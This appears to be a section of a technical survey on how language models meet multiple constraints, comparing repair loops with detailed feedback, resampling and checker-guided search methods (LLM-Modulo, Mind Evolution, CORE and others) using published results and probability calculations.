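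The models could write fuller answers under the same rules if they first answered freely and then rewrote the text to remove commas or "the". These rewrites were 59% to 96% as long as the free answers, compared with 13% to 52% for answers written under the rule from the start. The untuned versions of three models showed little or no consistent loss, which suggests that the loss comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The seven models were mostly small or from earlier generations, so the size of the loss may not apply to frontier models.

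When a judge rated one model's constrained and unconstrained answers separately, the average quality loss was 3.5%, compared with 23% when the same judge saw the two answers together. A benchmark that adds a separate quality rating to its constraint checks could therefore still miss most of the lost content, unless it also compares each answer with an unconstrained one.

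## Experiments on how much detail a repair loop needs

Suppose a prompt has eight constraints and a model meets each one 80% of the time, independently. A single answer meets all eight about 17% of the time. With resampling, the chance that at least one of three answers meets all eight is 42%. A repair loop could do much better if the model revised only the parts that failed and left the rest alone. After a first answer and two repairs, the chance that a given constraint is still unmet would be 0.2³, or 0.8%, and the answer would meet all eight constraints 94% of the time. Resampling would need about 15 answers to do as well.

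The main reason to expect detailed feedback to help is that it can identify which parts of a failed answer to keep, which pass/fail feedback doesn't do. If the model starts again from scratch after pass/fail feedback, the repair loop is just resampling with a longer prompt.

The calculation assumes that repairs do no damage, which is often false. A cheaper hotel may bring a trip within budget but require a longer stay than the traveler has planned. Suppose each repair still fixes 80% of the failed constraints but also breaks 10% of those already met. If $p_t$ is the chance that the answer in round *t* meets a given constraint, then:

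$$p_{t+1} = 0.9\,p_t + 0.8\,(1-p_t)$$

This chance settles at 8/9 (88.9%), and the all-pass rate per round near 39%. A checker that stops the loop at the first complete success improves on this, because the model can't then spoil a correct answer.

| Procedure | Chance of meeting all eight constraints |
|---|---|
| One answer | 17% |
| Three fresh answers, and a checker picks one that passes | 42% |
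| Three rounds, redoing only what failed | 94% |
| The same, but repairs break 10% of met constraints; a checker stops at the first success | 65% |
| The same, but nothing stops the loop and the third answer counts | 39% |

A repair loop gives the model more attempts, uses a checker to decide when to stop, and provides messages about what to fix. To measure the effect of the messages alone, an experiment has to keep the number of attempts and the stopping rule the same.

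### GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) came close to such an experiment. It tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four domains. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph coloring, it must color the points of a network so that connected points have different colors. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same kind of problem with disguised names, such as "succumb" for an action.

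A sound checker examined every answer and returned one of three kinds of feedback. Pass/fail feedback indicated only that the answer was wrong. First-error feedback identified one fault, such as a pair of connected points with the same color or the first illegal move. All-error feedback listed every fault. The loop ran for up to 15 rounds, and each new prompt included all earlier answers and their feedback. For comparison, the team also resampled by sending the original prompt up to 15 or 25 times until the checker accepted an answer.

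| Domain | One answer | Pass/fail | First error | All errors | 15 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph coloring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

(The Game of 24 has no all-error condition because an expression that doesn't make 24 has only one thing wrong with it.)

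Stechly and colleagues conclude that the level of feedback makes very little difference, and that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker. Three of the four domains fit this conclusion. In those three, scores differed by at most four points between kinds of feedback, which chance could easily produce with 100 problems, and 25 fresh samples did better than any repair loop.

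Blocksworld is an exception. Telling the model its first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, far more than chance would explain and 15 points higher than with 25 fresh samples. Listing all the errors gave 83%, so the benefit came from identifying one specific error, and listing the others added nothing.

The experiment does show that the checker matters. When GPT-4 judged its own answers, accuracy on graph coloring fell from 16% to 2%. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colorings, which explains the drop, because the loop kept discarding good answers and running out of time with worse ones. Generating more answers without a checker helped little. Choosing the most common of 15 answers gave an accuracy between 4% and 42%, depending on the domain, nearly the same as using a single answer.

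Resampling also used fewer tokens per attempt. A repair loop that runs all 15 rounds re-sends 105 earlier answers in total (none in the first prompt, one in the second, up to 14 in the last), while a resampling prompt stays the same length. Comparing 15 rounds with 15 samples therefore favors repair if the budget is measured in tokens.

### LLM-Modulo: a loop with one checker per constraint

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, proposed a general design for such loops. They argued that language models can't plan reliably by themselves but are good at suggesting candidate plans, which other programs should then check. The version that researchers tested on travel and scheduling works as follows:

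1. A program builds a prompt from the task, the available options (such as flights and hotels) and an example of the required format.
2. The model writes a complete plan.
3. A format checker tests whether code can read the plan. If it can't, the model is told about the format problem and tries again.
4. If the format is right, a set of checkers tests the constraints, and each one that finds a fault writes a message.
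5. A controller program combines the messages into one prompt, along with the original task and the latest plan, and asks the model for a corrected version.
6. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan, or after ten rounds.

One such prompt listed two problems: the stay in a Myrtle Beach room broke the room's minimum-nights rule, and the breakfast on day 3 was invalid or missing from the data. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that even sound checkers can't guarantee that the loop will find an acceptable plan. Whether it does depends on the model, since the checkers can only reject what it proposes.

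Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, tried the loop on TravelPlanner's 180 validation queries, giving the model all the travel information in advance. GPT-4-Turbo's results were:

| | Commonsense constraints: share met | Plans meeting all of them | Hard constraints: share met | Plans meeting all of them | Plans meeting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
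| One answer | 84.9% | 25.6% | 51.9% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Up to ten rounds | 89.2% | 40.6% | 62.1% | 39.4% | 20.6% |

The final pass rate rose by 16 points, although the share of commonsense constraints met rose by only four. The contrast was sharper with GPT-3.5-Turbo, where the loop produced a few complete successes without improving the typical plan. Its final pass rate rose from zero to 5%, while its share of commonsense constraints met fell slightly, from 61.5% to 59.8%, partly because it delivered fewer plans.

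The team also removed some of the checkers from the GPT-3.5-Turbo loop. Of the 180 plans, nine met every constraint with all the checkers, five with only the commonsense checkers, three with only the hard-constraint checkers, and two with only the format checker. These counts are too small to rank the checkers. The team noted that when a checker is removed, the model no longer receives its messages, and the loop may accept a plan that breaks the unchecked constraint.

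Later in 2024, Gundawar and colleagues extended the test to newer models and to the three kinds of task in Natural Plan. The table gives accuracy with one answer and with up to ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trips between cities | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meetings with friends | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
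| Calendar appointments | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

For the calendar tasks, the team accepted every valid time instead of a single reference answer. All twelve scores rose, but the table compares one answer with up to ten, and there was no resampling control. The largest jump, GPT-4o's on trips, may also come from corrected formatting. Its initial score of 3.4% was lower than that of the smaller version of the model, which suggests that many of its first answers failed on format.

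In a follow-up on the calendar tasks, GPT-4o-mini received either all the messages, only the first one, or a bare statement that the time didn't work. The bare statement gave consistently lower accuracy, while the first message alone did about as well as the full set, as in Blocksworld. Showing the model more of its rejected answers also raised accuracy, but adding the criticism of each one made no significant difference. A working day has few possible slots, so a list of rejected times may be nearly as useful as the reasons for rejecting them.

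In these tests, detailed verdicts helped most when the controller acted on them directly instead of relying on the model to do so. Some hotels can never work for a given trip, such as one with a seven-night minimum when the traveler is staying for five. Once a checker had rejected such a hotel, the controller deleted it from the list of options in later prompts. This raised GPT-4o's TravelPlanner score from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 12.2% to 12.7%. The GPT-4o loop without this filter had scored 23.9% in the main test and 21.1% here, so a difference of two or three points could be chance, but a gain of 15 points is unlikely to be.

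### How much of the gain comes from stopping?

More recently, Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared different amounts of feedback in *GraphInstruct*, a benchmark in which models generate networks to a specification. They gave GPT-4o-mini three rounds per task and varied how much feedback it received. The quality score, from 0 to 1, combines constraint checks with other criteria, so it isn't an all-pass rate.

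| Condition | Quality | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers, no checker | 0.749 | – |
| Pass/fail feedback | 0.795 | 0.046 |
| Feedback names the type of constraint that failed | 0.802 | 0.008 |
| Feedback names each failed constraint, with required and actual values | 0.810 | 0.008 |

In Wei and colleagues' experiments, pass/fail feedback alone accounted for 0.046 of the total gain of 0.061, or 75%, and full detail added only 0.015. Allowing five rounds instead of three, with full detail, added nearly as much (0.011). The scores then levelled off, with differences that the team treats as mostly noise. These figures don't support the team's conclusion that the gain comes mainly from richer feedback rather than more rounds.

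Even the 0.046 from the first step in the table combines the effects of a feedback message and a stopping rule. Without a checker, the model produced three answers and only the last one counted, even if an earlier one was correct. In the pass/fail condition, the checker ended the loop as soon as an answer passed. Separating the two effects would require another condition, in which the model draws fresh answers and the checker keeps the first one that passes.

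### Messages that say where the fault is

Knowing which requirement failed may not show where to make the change. This is a common problem in programming, where a failed test shows that a result is wrong but not which line caused it. Yao, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, trained a small model to predict that line. The small model uses the code and the probabilities that the language model gave to each piece of it, because language models tend to be less confident where they make mistakes. In each of up to five rounds, the language model receives the test results and the most suspicious line, then rewrites the program.

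The prediction helped even though it isn't a check and is often wrong. In a separate evaluation, the top-ranked line was correct 67% of the time. The table shows the share of problems that GPT-4o-mini solved on LiveCodeBench, which uses competition problems, and BigCodeBench, which uses practical tasks involving many software libraries.

| Feedback | LiveCodeBench, one revision per round | LiveCodeBench, ten per round | BigCodeBench, one per round | BigCodeBench, ten per round |
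|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 50.3% | 58.3% | 53.8% | 59.5% |
| Suspicious line only | 50.9% | 55.4% | 50.4% | 58.4% |
| Both | 54.9% | 65.1% | 58.5% | 69.7% |

With one revision per round, adding the suspicious line to the test results raised scores by about five points on each benchmark. This is good evidence that the added detail helps, because the number of attempts and the stopping rule were the same with and without it. With ten revisions per round, the gain was seven to ten points. However, each of the ten prompts specified a different line, so some of the extra gain may come from the revisions being more varied, as they likely were, than ten answers to a single prompt.

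Yao and colleagues also compared their method with resampling. With ten revisions per round, their method beat the best of ten fresh programs by 4 points on LiveCodeBench and 17 on BigCodeBench, averaged over five language models. But ten revisions in each of five rounds can add up to 50 programs, five times as many as resampling had.

The version with one revision per round makes at most six programs. The best of ten fresh programs did better than this version with four of the five models on LiveCodeBench, but worse with four of the five on BigCodeBench. Mistakes in using a library may be easier to correct from an error message than a bad choice of algorithm, though the experiment didn't test this.

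Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, studied a harder case of the same problem. eBPF programs run inside the core of the Linux operating system, but only after a checker proves that they are safe. When the proof fails, the checker reports the instruction where it stopped, though the mistake is often earlier. For instance, a program may test that an address is within bounds and then lose track of what the address refers to, but the error appears only when a later line uses the address. The team reproduced 235 real rejections and found one error message that had nine different underlying causes. In 44 of the cases, the source code was correct and the fix was a change to the compiler, the environment or the checker.

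The tool bpfix reads the checker's long log and identifies what the proof required and where the program stopped meeting that requirement. Language models then received 75 broken programs, with either the raw log or bpfix's diagnosis.

| Model | Raw log, one attempt | Diagnosis, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 22 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| GLM 5.2 | 28 of 75 | 38 of 75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0 of 75 | 8 of 75 |

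The tool needs only the log as input, so anything it reports about the failure was already in the log for the models to find. The diagnosis is also much shorter than the log, and three of the raw logs were too long for the smallest model to read at all. The models therefore gained from a better selection of facts rather than from more facts. The diagnosis also includes a line of advice on how to repair the program, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of giving the fault's location.

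Replacing the raw log with a diagnosis helped Qwen3.6 27B more than a retry did. The model repaired 38 programs on its first attempt with the diagnosis, compared with 30 using the raw log and one retry. With both the diagnosis and a retry, it repaired 44. For GLM 5.2, the retry narrowed the gap between the two inputs from ten programs to five.

The diagnosis helped most where the log was least clear. With it, the safety checker rejected 10 of Qwen3.6's programs, down from 19. The number that failed ordinary functional tests barely changed (9 and 10), as expected, since the diagnosis explains only the safety proof.

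### Feedback from a critic that may be wrong

In all the experiments above except GPT-4's attempts to judge its own answers, a program decided whether to continue. *Feedback as an Interface* (Liu, Tomori and colleagues, 2026) studied repair without such a program. One language model translated a sentence, another (or the same one) gave the translation a mark out of 100 and commented on it, and the first model then revised the translation. A further model rewrote the comments in a short and a long form. Both were meant to keep the mark, the main problem and the recommendation, but the long form also kept the supporting detail.

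Short comments led to better translations than long ones in all 42 combinations of seven models and six language directions. Translations averaged 83.3 on an automatic quality score after short comments and 80.7 after long ones. A second automatic measure, applied to 1,008 examples, also favored short comments. However, neither kind of comment improved the translations. The originals averaged 83.5 over a larger set that included the same kinds of sentence. The short comments mainly did less harm, so this is less direct evidence against detail than it seems.

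Much of the harm probably came from revising translations that were already good. No checker stopped the loop for these, so even a translation that scored 95 was sent back with criticism. With the original comments, Gemma3-27B's average score across critics fell from 85.6 to 83.4, while that of the weaker Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.7 to 82.5. When the models revised their translations without comments, the score rose by 0.4 on a sample of 2,700.

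A long comment from an unreliable critic also gives the reviser more claims to act on, any of which may be false or trivial. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how many of the comments were accurate, so we can't tell from their results whether the long comments did harm because of their length or because the extra points were wrong. Within each form, the length of a comment had almost no relation to the quality of the revision, which suggests that length alone wasn't the cause. The finding is about opinions on a translation and may not apply to a message such as "410 words; the limit is 400", which is short and either true or false.

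### A benchmark with repair built in

*Ask, Fail, Repeat* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Meeseeks, a benchmark that, unlike most, scores a model's corrections as well as its first answer. It has more than 700 prompts in Chinese, most with several requirements, such as how many comments to write and how long each should be. After each answer, an evaluator that combines code with language models gives the model feedback on which requirements it failed and why, and the model answers again, for three turns in all. The evaluator agreed with human annotators 98.4% of the time.

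| Model | All-pass rate, turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Share of the initial failures recovered (net) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high effort) | 58.3% | 73.4% | 78.1% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 48.2% | 61.3% | 69.7% | 42% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.9% | 57.3% | 66.1% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 45.3% | 53.1% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27.8% | 39.5% | 42.8% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27.8% | 41.7% | 47.1% | 27% |
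| GPT-4o-mini | 26.5% | 35.2% | 39.5% | 18% |

(The last column is calculated from the published rates. The text of the paper speaks of gains of over 50 percentage points for most models, but the largest is 30. Most of the rates did rise by more than 50% of their initial value.)

The first-turn score doesn't fully predict the third, so scoring corrections measures something that a first-answer benchmark misses. The two Qwen models started level and ended four points apart, with the smaller one ahead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 12 points higher with reasoning than without it in the first turn, but less than four points higher in the third. Wang and colleagues suggest that the conversation partly replaces the model's own reasoning by making the model go back over the requirements.

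These gains don't show that the feedback worked, because the benchmark has no control in which models try again without feedback. If all the prompts were equally hard, at least one of three independent answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fully succeed 74% of the time, more than the 66% it reached with feedback. Differences in difficulty between prompts would lower the 74% figure, as in Vasileva's resampling test, but these data don't show whether it would fall below 66%.

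Detailed feedback also has limits here. After two rounds of feedback on their errors, GPT-4o-mini still met only 49% of the word-count requirements and o3-mini met 81%. Telling a model that it was ten words over does little to help if it can't keep count while writing.

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is coupling, where changing an answer to satisfy one constraint affects others. In graph coloring, recoloring a point to fix one connection can create a clash on another, and more detailed feedback didn't help GPT-4 there. In TravelPlanner, as Gundawar and colleagues point out, changing the hotel affects both transport and the budget. The opening calculation puts repair at 39% or 65% in this situation, instead of 94%. A benchmark that records every verdict in every round could measure the damage, which a final score doesn't show, by counting the constraints that an answer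 met before a repair but not after it.

Coupling can't be the whole explanation, because moving one block in Blocksworld also changes which later moves are possible, yet naming the first error helped a great deal. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problem structure and the same kind of feedback but uses unfamiliar words, and there naming the first error didn't help GPT-4. The difference must lie in how well the model could use the feedback. GPT-4 solved 40% of the ordinary problems at the first attempt and 4% of the Mystery Blocksworld problems.

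A model seems to need some competence at a task before it can use a detailed message. The filtered hotel list helped GPT-4o far more than GPT-4o-mini, and on Meeseeks the models with better first answers generally recovered more of their failures. One exception is Qwen2.5 3B, which repaired no eBPF programs from the raw log but eight from the diagnosis, perhaps because the diagnosis already contains part of the reasoning and suggests the repair. When a model's answer is already right, criticism can only make it worse, as it did for the stronger translators.

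The benefit of stopping at the first success explains some of the apparent conflict between the GraphInstruct and translation results. In the opening example, it raised the result from 39% to 65% with the same model and the same messages. If an experiment adds a checker and feedback together, this gain looks like an effect of the feedback, and if it has no checker, the feedback looks responsible for damage that a stopping rule would have prevented. Comparisons between different messages within the same loop avoid both errors. In four of the comparisons here (Blocksworld, the calendar tasks, the lower rows of the GraphInstruct table and FLARE with one revision per round), a specific message did better than a vague one, by amounts that range from slight to 27 points. The other two, graph coloring and Mystery Blocksworld, show no benefit.

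Budgets are harder to equalize. A repair prompt contains earlier answers, so it uses more tokens than a fresh one, and some methods make several revisions per round. When Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for several calendar solutions at a time, accuracy after ten rounds rose from 61.6% to 87.4%. This was a larger gain than any change in the feedback produced on those tasks, but the method also generated many more candidates. Tree and population searches extend this idea. A fair test would give repair and resampling the same number of tokens and the same checker. Such a test favors resampling when the prompt is long and answers vary a lot, and repair when most of an answer is already right and the feedback identifies a fault the model can fix.

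## Search methods that use constraint checkers

A search produces many complete or partial answers and keeps, extends or abandons each one, whereas a repair loop revises one answer at a time. The options available to a search depend on what the checker returns.

| What the checker returns | What a search can do |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject, for a complete answer | Draw again until the checker accepts an answer |
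| The number of unmet constraints in a complete answer | Keep the best answers and build new ones from them |
| Whether an unfinished answer can still succeed | Abandon a bad start early |
| Which earlier choices conflict | Return to the latest of them and avoid that combination from then on |

A checker's mistakes can also do more harm when it checks partial answers. If it wrongly rejects a complete answer, resampling loses one draw, but if it wrongly rejects an opening sentence, the search may lose every answer that begins with that sentence.

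### Checking answers before they are finished

Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, calculated how many calls to a language model early checks can avoid. They treat the model as a black box that receives a text and returns one more token. The task is to produce a text that meets the constraint and that the model has some chance of writing. Their ideal checker accepts an unfinished text only if some continuation would meet the constraint.

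In their simplest example, the model writes *D* digits, one per call. Each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only a string of zeros is correct. Resampling the whole string until it is correct takes $2^D$ attempts on average, or $2^D \times D$ calls. With a check after every digit, the search redraws only the wrong digit and needs 2*D* calls on average. For 20 digits, that is 40 calls instead of about 21 million.

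Botta and colleagues also prove that some tasks are intractable without a checker for unfinished answers. In one, the string must contain an even number of 1s. The model writes all but the last digit at random, then always adds the digit that makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret sequence. A search can only guess the sequence, and each wrong guess rules out one of $2^{D-1}$ possibilities. The paper gives $2^{D-1}$ as the minimum average number of calls, but guessing in order would take about half as many, which is still exponential. The task is hard because the model almost never writes the right last digit. The ideal checker wouldn't help, because every unfinished string can still be completed with an even number of 1s.

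In the other task, the constraint is hard to satisfy. Given *D* whole numbers, the answer must select some that add up to an exact target. Checking a selection takes one sum, but finding a correct one is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. With the ideal checker, a search could decide on the numbers one at a time, using at most two checks for each. But to judge an unfinished selection, the checker has to determine whether the remaining numbers can complete the sum, which is the same hard problem.

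Many everyday constraints are easier to check early. A response breaks a letter ban permanently as soon as it uses a banned letter. In Vasileva's tests this usually happened near the start, so an early check could have avoided generating most of the response. For a travel budget, a program can add the cheapest remaining options to the cost so far to see whether the plan can still stay within budget. A required word is harder to check early, because an unfinished essay can nearly always still include it.

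Early checks can also change how often a search produces each correct answer. Suppose a string of three binary digits must contain at least one 0. Resampling produces each of the seven valid strings equally often. A digit-by-digit search accepts "1" and then "11", and then has to add a 0, so it produces 110 a quarter of the time and each of the other six strings an eighth of the time. Similarly, a model that must use "solar" in a 50-word text could write 49 words without it and then have to end on "solar".

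Botta and colleagues also trained small checkers and had the search delete the last few tokens when a checker predicted an error. On 10,000 unusual prompts that required balanced brackets, this cut the average number of errors from 240 to 179. When the model CodeLlama wrote test cases for a Python function, the share of distinct, correct cases rose from 66.0% to 71.4%, but results without the checker varied so much between runs that this gain could be due to chance. An exact checker reached only 71.9%, so better checking would have added little.

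### Mind Evolution: building on the best complete answers

Mind Evolution, the search method by Lee and colleagues that solved TravelPlanner, checks only complete plans. Like LLM-Modulo, it gives the model messages about unmet constraints, but it also develops many plans at once:

1. The model writes five plans independently. A program checks each one, and the model revises it three times, which makes 20 plans.
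2. The program gives every plan a score, with a penalty for each unmet constraint, and writes messages that describe the faults.
3. To start a new plan, the search draws up to five existing plans as "parents", favoring those with high scores. One time in six it uses no parents, which keeps new ideas coming in.
4. The model writes a critique of the parents based on the program's messages, then combines them into one new plan. Three more rounds of checking and revision follow.
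5. Four separate populations, or "islands", develop in this way. The search regularly copies each island's five best plans to the next island. Every three generations, it replaces the two weakest populations with strong plans from the others.
6. The search stops when a plan meets every constraint, or after ten generations. The maximum is 800 plans.

Step 3 depends on the score. With only pass/fail verdicts, every failed plan would be an equally good parent.

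Lee and colleagues compared this method with two others. Resampling (best-of-N in the paper) generated up to 800 plans, and sequential revision ran ten separate repair loops of 80 turns each. All three methods used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the same checking program. The table gives the share of validation tasks each method solved and its average cost per task at October 2024 prices.

| Task | One answer | Resampling | Ten repair loops | Mind Evolution |
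|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 5.6% | 55.6% ($0.47) | 82.8% ($2.75) | 95.6% ($0.29) |
| Natural Plan, trips | 20.6% | 77.2% ($0.10) | 74.4% ($3.23) | 96.2% ($0.17) |
| Natural Plan, meetings | 20.8% | 69.4% ($0.39) | 62.0% ($2.53) | 85.0% ($0.52) |

The three methods had the same limit on the number of plans, but their costs differed. Mind Evolution cost the least on TravelPlanner but more than resampling on the other two tasks. The repair loops were expensive because their prompts were long. On TravelPlanner they used 35.5 million input tokens per task, compared with 3.1 million for Mind Evolution. After Lee and colleagues gave the unsolved tasks to the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mind Evolution had solved all 180 TravelPlanner validation queries and 999 of the 1,000 test queries in total.

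Resampling may have done badly on TravelPlanner because the prompt doesn't state the commonsense constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest that the other methods got these constraints from the checker's messages. If so, listing them in the prompt would have provided some of the same benefit.

They also measured what each part of the method contributes on TravelPlanner, adding one part at a time:

| Version | Queries solved |
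|---|---|
| Selection by score, with no critique or messages | 46.1% |
| Adding the critique | 71.1% |
| Adding task-specific questions to guide the critique | 76.1% |
| Adding the checker's messages | 91.1% |
| Letting the model choose varied plans to replace weak islands | 95.6% |

The messages added 15 points, or 27 of the 180 queries. This is good evidence for detailed feedback, because the search had the same scores, stopping rule and maximum number of plans with and without it. (The same program guided the search and judged the final plans, which matters for how far the scores can be trusted.)

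The version that used only scores, ranking plans by their unmet constraints, solved fewer queries than resampling did (46.1% versus 55.6%). One possible reason, which the experiment didn't test, is that new plans resembled their parents and repeated their faults, while resampling produced more varied plans.

### CORE: returning to the choice that caused the failure

A search that builds an answer step by step can reach a dead end long after the choice that caused it. Suppose a program has to color a network with three colors so that connected points differ. It colors A red, B green and C blue, then colors D, E and F. The next point, G, is connected to A, B and C, so no color is left for it. A search that always undoes the latest choice first may try all 27 combinations of colors for D, E and F before it changes C, although none of them frees a color for G.

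*CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker that returns the choices that conflict, such as A red, B green and C blue. The search goes straight back to C, the latest of these choices. It also stores the conflicting combination so that it can reject that combination in future without calling the checker. Constraint solvers have used this technique since the 1990s, and *CORE* applies it to choices proposed by a language model.

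The checker must prove that no valid answer contains all the choices in the conflict. This is easy in network coloring but can take more work in other problems. Song and colleagues give an example from the Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6, which can make 24 as 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4). If the model starts with 1 + 3 = 4, the remaining numbers are 4, 4 and 6, which can't make 24. The first step is therefore a conflict by itself, and the search can go straight back to it and try a different one. But to prove the conflict, the checker must try every way of combining 4, 4 and 6. This is part of the search, and a count of checker calls doesn't include it.

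Song and colleagues prove that CORE finds a valid answer whenever one exists, under six conditions:

1. Every conflict that the checker returns is genuine.
2. Each step has a finite number of choices, and the number of steps is limited.
3. When the search returns to a step, the model eventually proposes every allowed choice.
4. The checker never rejects an unfinished answer that could still become valid.
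5. The final check accepts every valid complete answer and no others.
6. The search doesn't run out of budget.

The third condition is hard for a language model to meet, because the model may never propose an unusual choice. In the experiments with language models, the search requested four proposals per step and stopped after 32 checker calls, so a failed search doesn't prove that no answer exists.

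Song and colleagues tested the search rule by itself on 2,000 random networks, each with at least one valid three-coloring. A simple program proposed the colors instead of a language model. The table gives the median number of checker calls.

| Points in the network | Undo the latest choice first | Jump back to the conflict | CORE (jump and store conflicts) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 32 | 31 | 31 | 3.1% |
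| 24 | 95 | 70 | 69 | 27.4% |
| 30 | 223.5 | 147 | 134.5 | 39.8% |
| 36 | 267 | 189 | 173.5 | 35.0% |

Most of the reduction in calls comes from the jumps. All three methods solved every network, so CORE made the search faster but did not change the success rate. It helped most on the hardest networks. At 36 points, the mean fell by 57%, from 546 calls to 235.

With language models, CORE also solved slightly more problems than Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores several partial solutions in parallel. On five sets of mathematics, puzzle and programming tasks, CORE's average success rate was 75.9% against 72.5% when both methods used Qwen2.5-7B, and 84.2% against 81.8% when both used Qwen3-8B. Tree of Thoughts made over 50% more checker calls than CORE.

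In CORE, search worked better when the checker identified the specific choices that conflicted, which numbered 2.7 on average. When the checker instead reported every choice made so far as conflicting, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.8%, and the number of checker calls rose from 10.9 to 16.1 per problem.

### Checking code while the model writes it

A compiler, like the eBPF checker, may report an error well after the mistake that caused it. *Verifiers in the Loop* (Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by going back in increasingly large steps. Its system translates programs from C to Rust and from JavaScript to TypeScript. Each time the model finishes a statement, a block or a function, the system turns the unfinished program into something the compiler can read and checks it. If the check passes, the system saves that point. Otherwise, it deletes the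 last statement, adds the error message to the prompt and has the model try again. If the same error returns, it deletes the enclosing block or function.

For example, a Rust program might pass a message to a function and then try to print it. The compiler rejects the print statement because the function has taken ownership of the message. Passing a copy to the function would fix the error, but the model can't make that change if the system deletes only the print statement.

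With Qwen3-4B, the new system's translations compiled for 82.0% of C programs, compared with 72.3% for a repair loop on complete programs with the same token limit. For JavaScript, the share that passed the type checks rose from 33.3% to 46.0%. On a subset of 200 C programs, resampling and taking the best of 32 attempts gave a translation that compiled for 44.5% of programs, compared with 84.5% for the new system.

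Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the system in a test on 100 C programs. The full version succeeded on 85%. The success rate fell to 74% without the error messages during writing, and to 79% when the system could delete only one statement at a time.

However, a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. In tests, 8.3% of the translations behaved like the original C programs, compared with 9.3% for the repair loop, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 246 translations that compiled, only about 25 were correct. The extra checks raised the score that the compiler measured, but there was no sign that they improved behavior.

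### Using a judge's verdicts to write new answers

Many methods use a language model's judgments only to choose the best of several answers, which can't help if all of them are wrong. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (Tomihari and Ichikawa, 2026) also uses them to write new answers. Its method, Verify-Repair-Reselect, has the model judge whether each answer meets each criterion, with "unknown" as a third option. If no answer scores well, or if at least three judgments on essential criteria are "unknown", the model writes three more answers: a repair of the best one, a repair of the second best, and a solution with a new approach. It then chooses between the original winner and the new answers that pass basic checks.

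Tomihari and Ichikawa tested two models on eight benchmarks. The method did better than a selection-only method in nine of the 16 combinations, tied in four and did worse in three. Among LiveCodeBench problems for which all five initial answers were wrong, it solved 18 of 117 with Gemma 4 31B and 7 of 215 with Qwen3-32B.

These recoveries show that new answers can solve problems that choosing among the initial answers cannot, but they do not show that the judgments caused the improvement. One of the three new answers takes a fresh approach, and the experiment had no control that drew three more answers without using the judgments. With Gemma, the method also failed on 18 problems that had at least one correct initial answer. These failures offset the recoveries, so the method solved as many problems as a perfect judge would have by choosing among the original five answers.

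### How false acceptance limits resampling

If a checker sometimes accepts wrong answers, drawing more answers can't make it more reliable. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right, *a* the share that are right and accepted, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. The share of all answers that it accepts is then $s = a + f(1-p)$. After *N* independent draws on one task, the chance of ending with a right answer is:

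$$\frac{a}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big)$$

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are right. The part in parentheses is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, and only this part grows with more draws.

On CSE's prompts with eight constraints, 5.7% of answers met every constraint. Suppose a checker accepts all of these and wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. Of every 1,000 answers, it accepts 57 right ones and about 47 wrong ones, so only 55% of the accepted answers are right. If every prompt is equally hard and the search stops at the first accepted answer, the results are:

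| Maximum draws | Ends with a right answer | Ends with a wrong answer | Nothing accepted | Right answer, with a sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 4.7% | 89.6% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 23.2% | 19.1% | 57.7% | 25.4% |
| 20 | 48.7% | 40.3% | 11.1% | 69.1% |
| 100 | 54.7% | 45.3% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

The faulty checker does almost as well as a sound one with five draws, but much worse with 100. False rejection lowers the limit further. If the checker also rejected half of the right answers, only 38% of accepted answers would be right. A sound checker that rejected as many right answers would only make the search slower.

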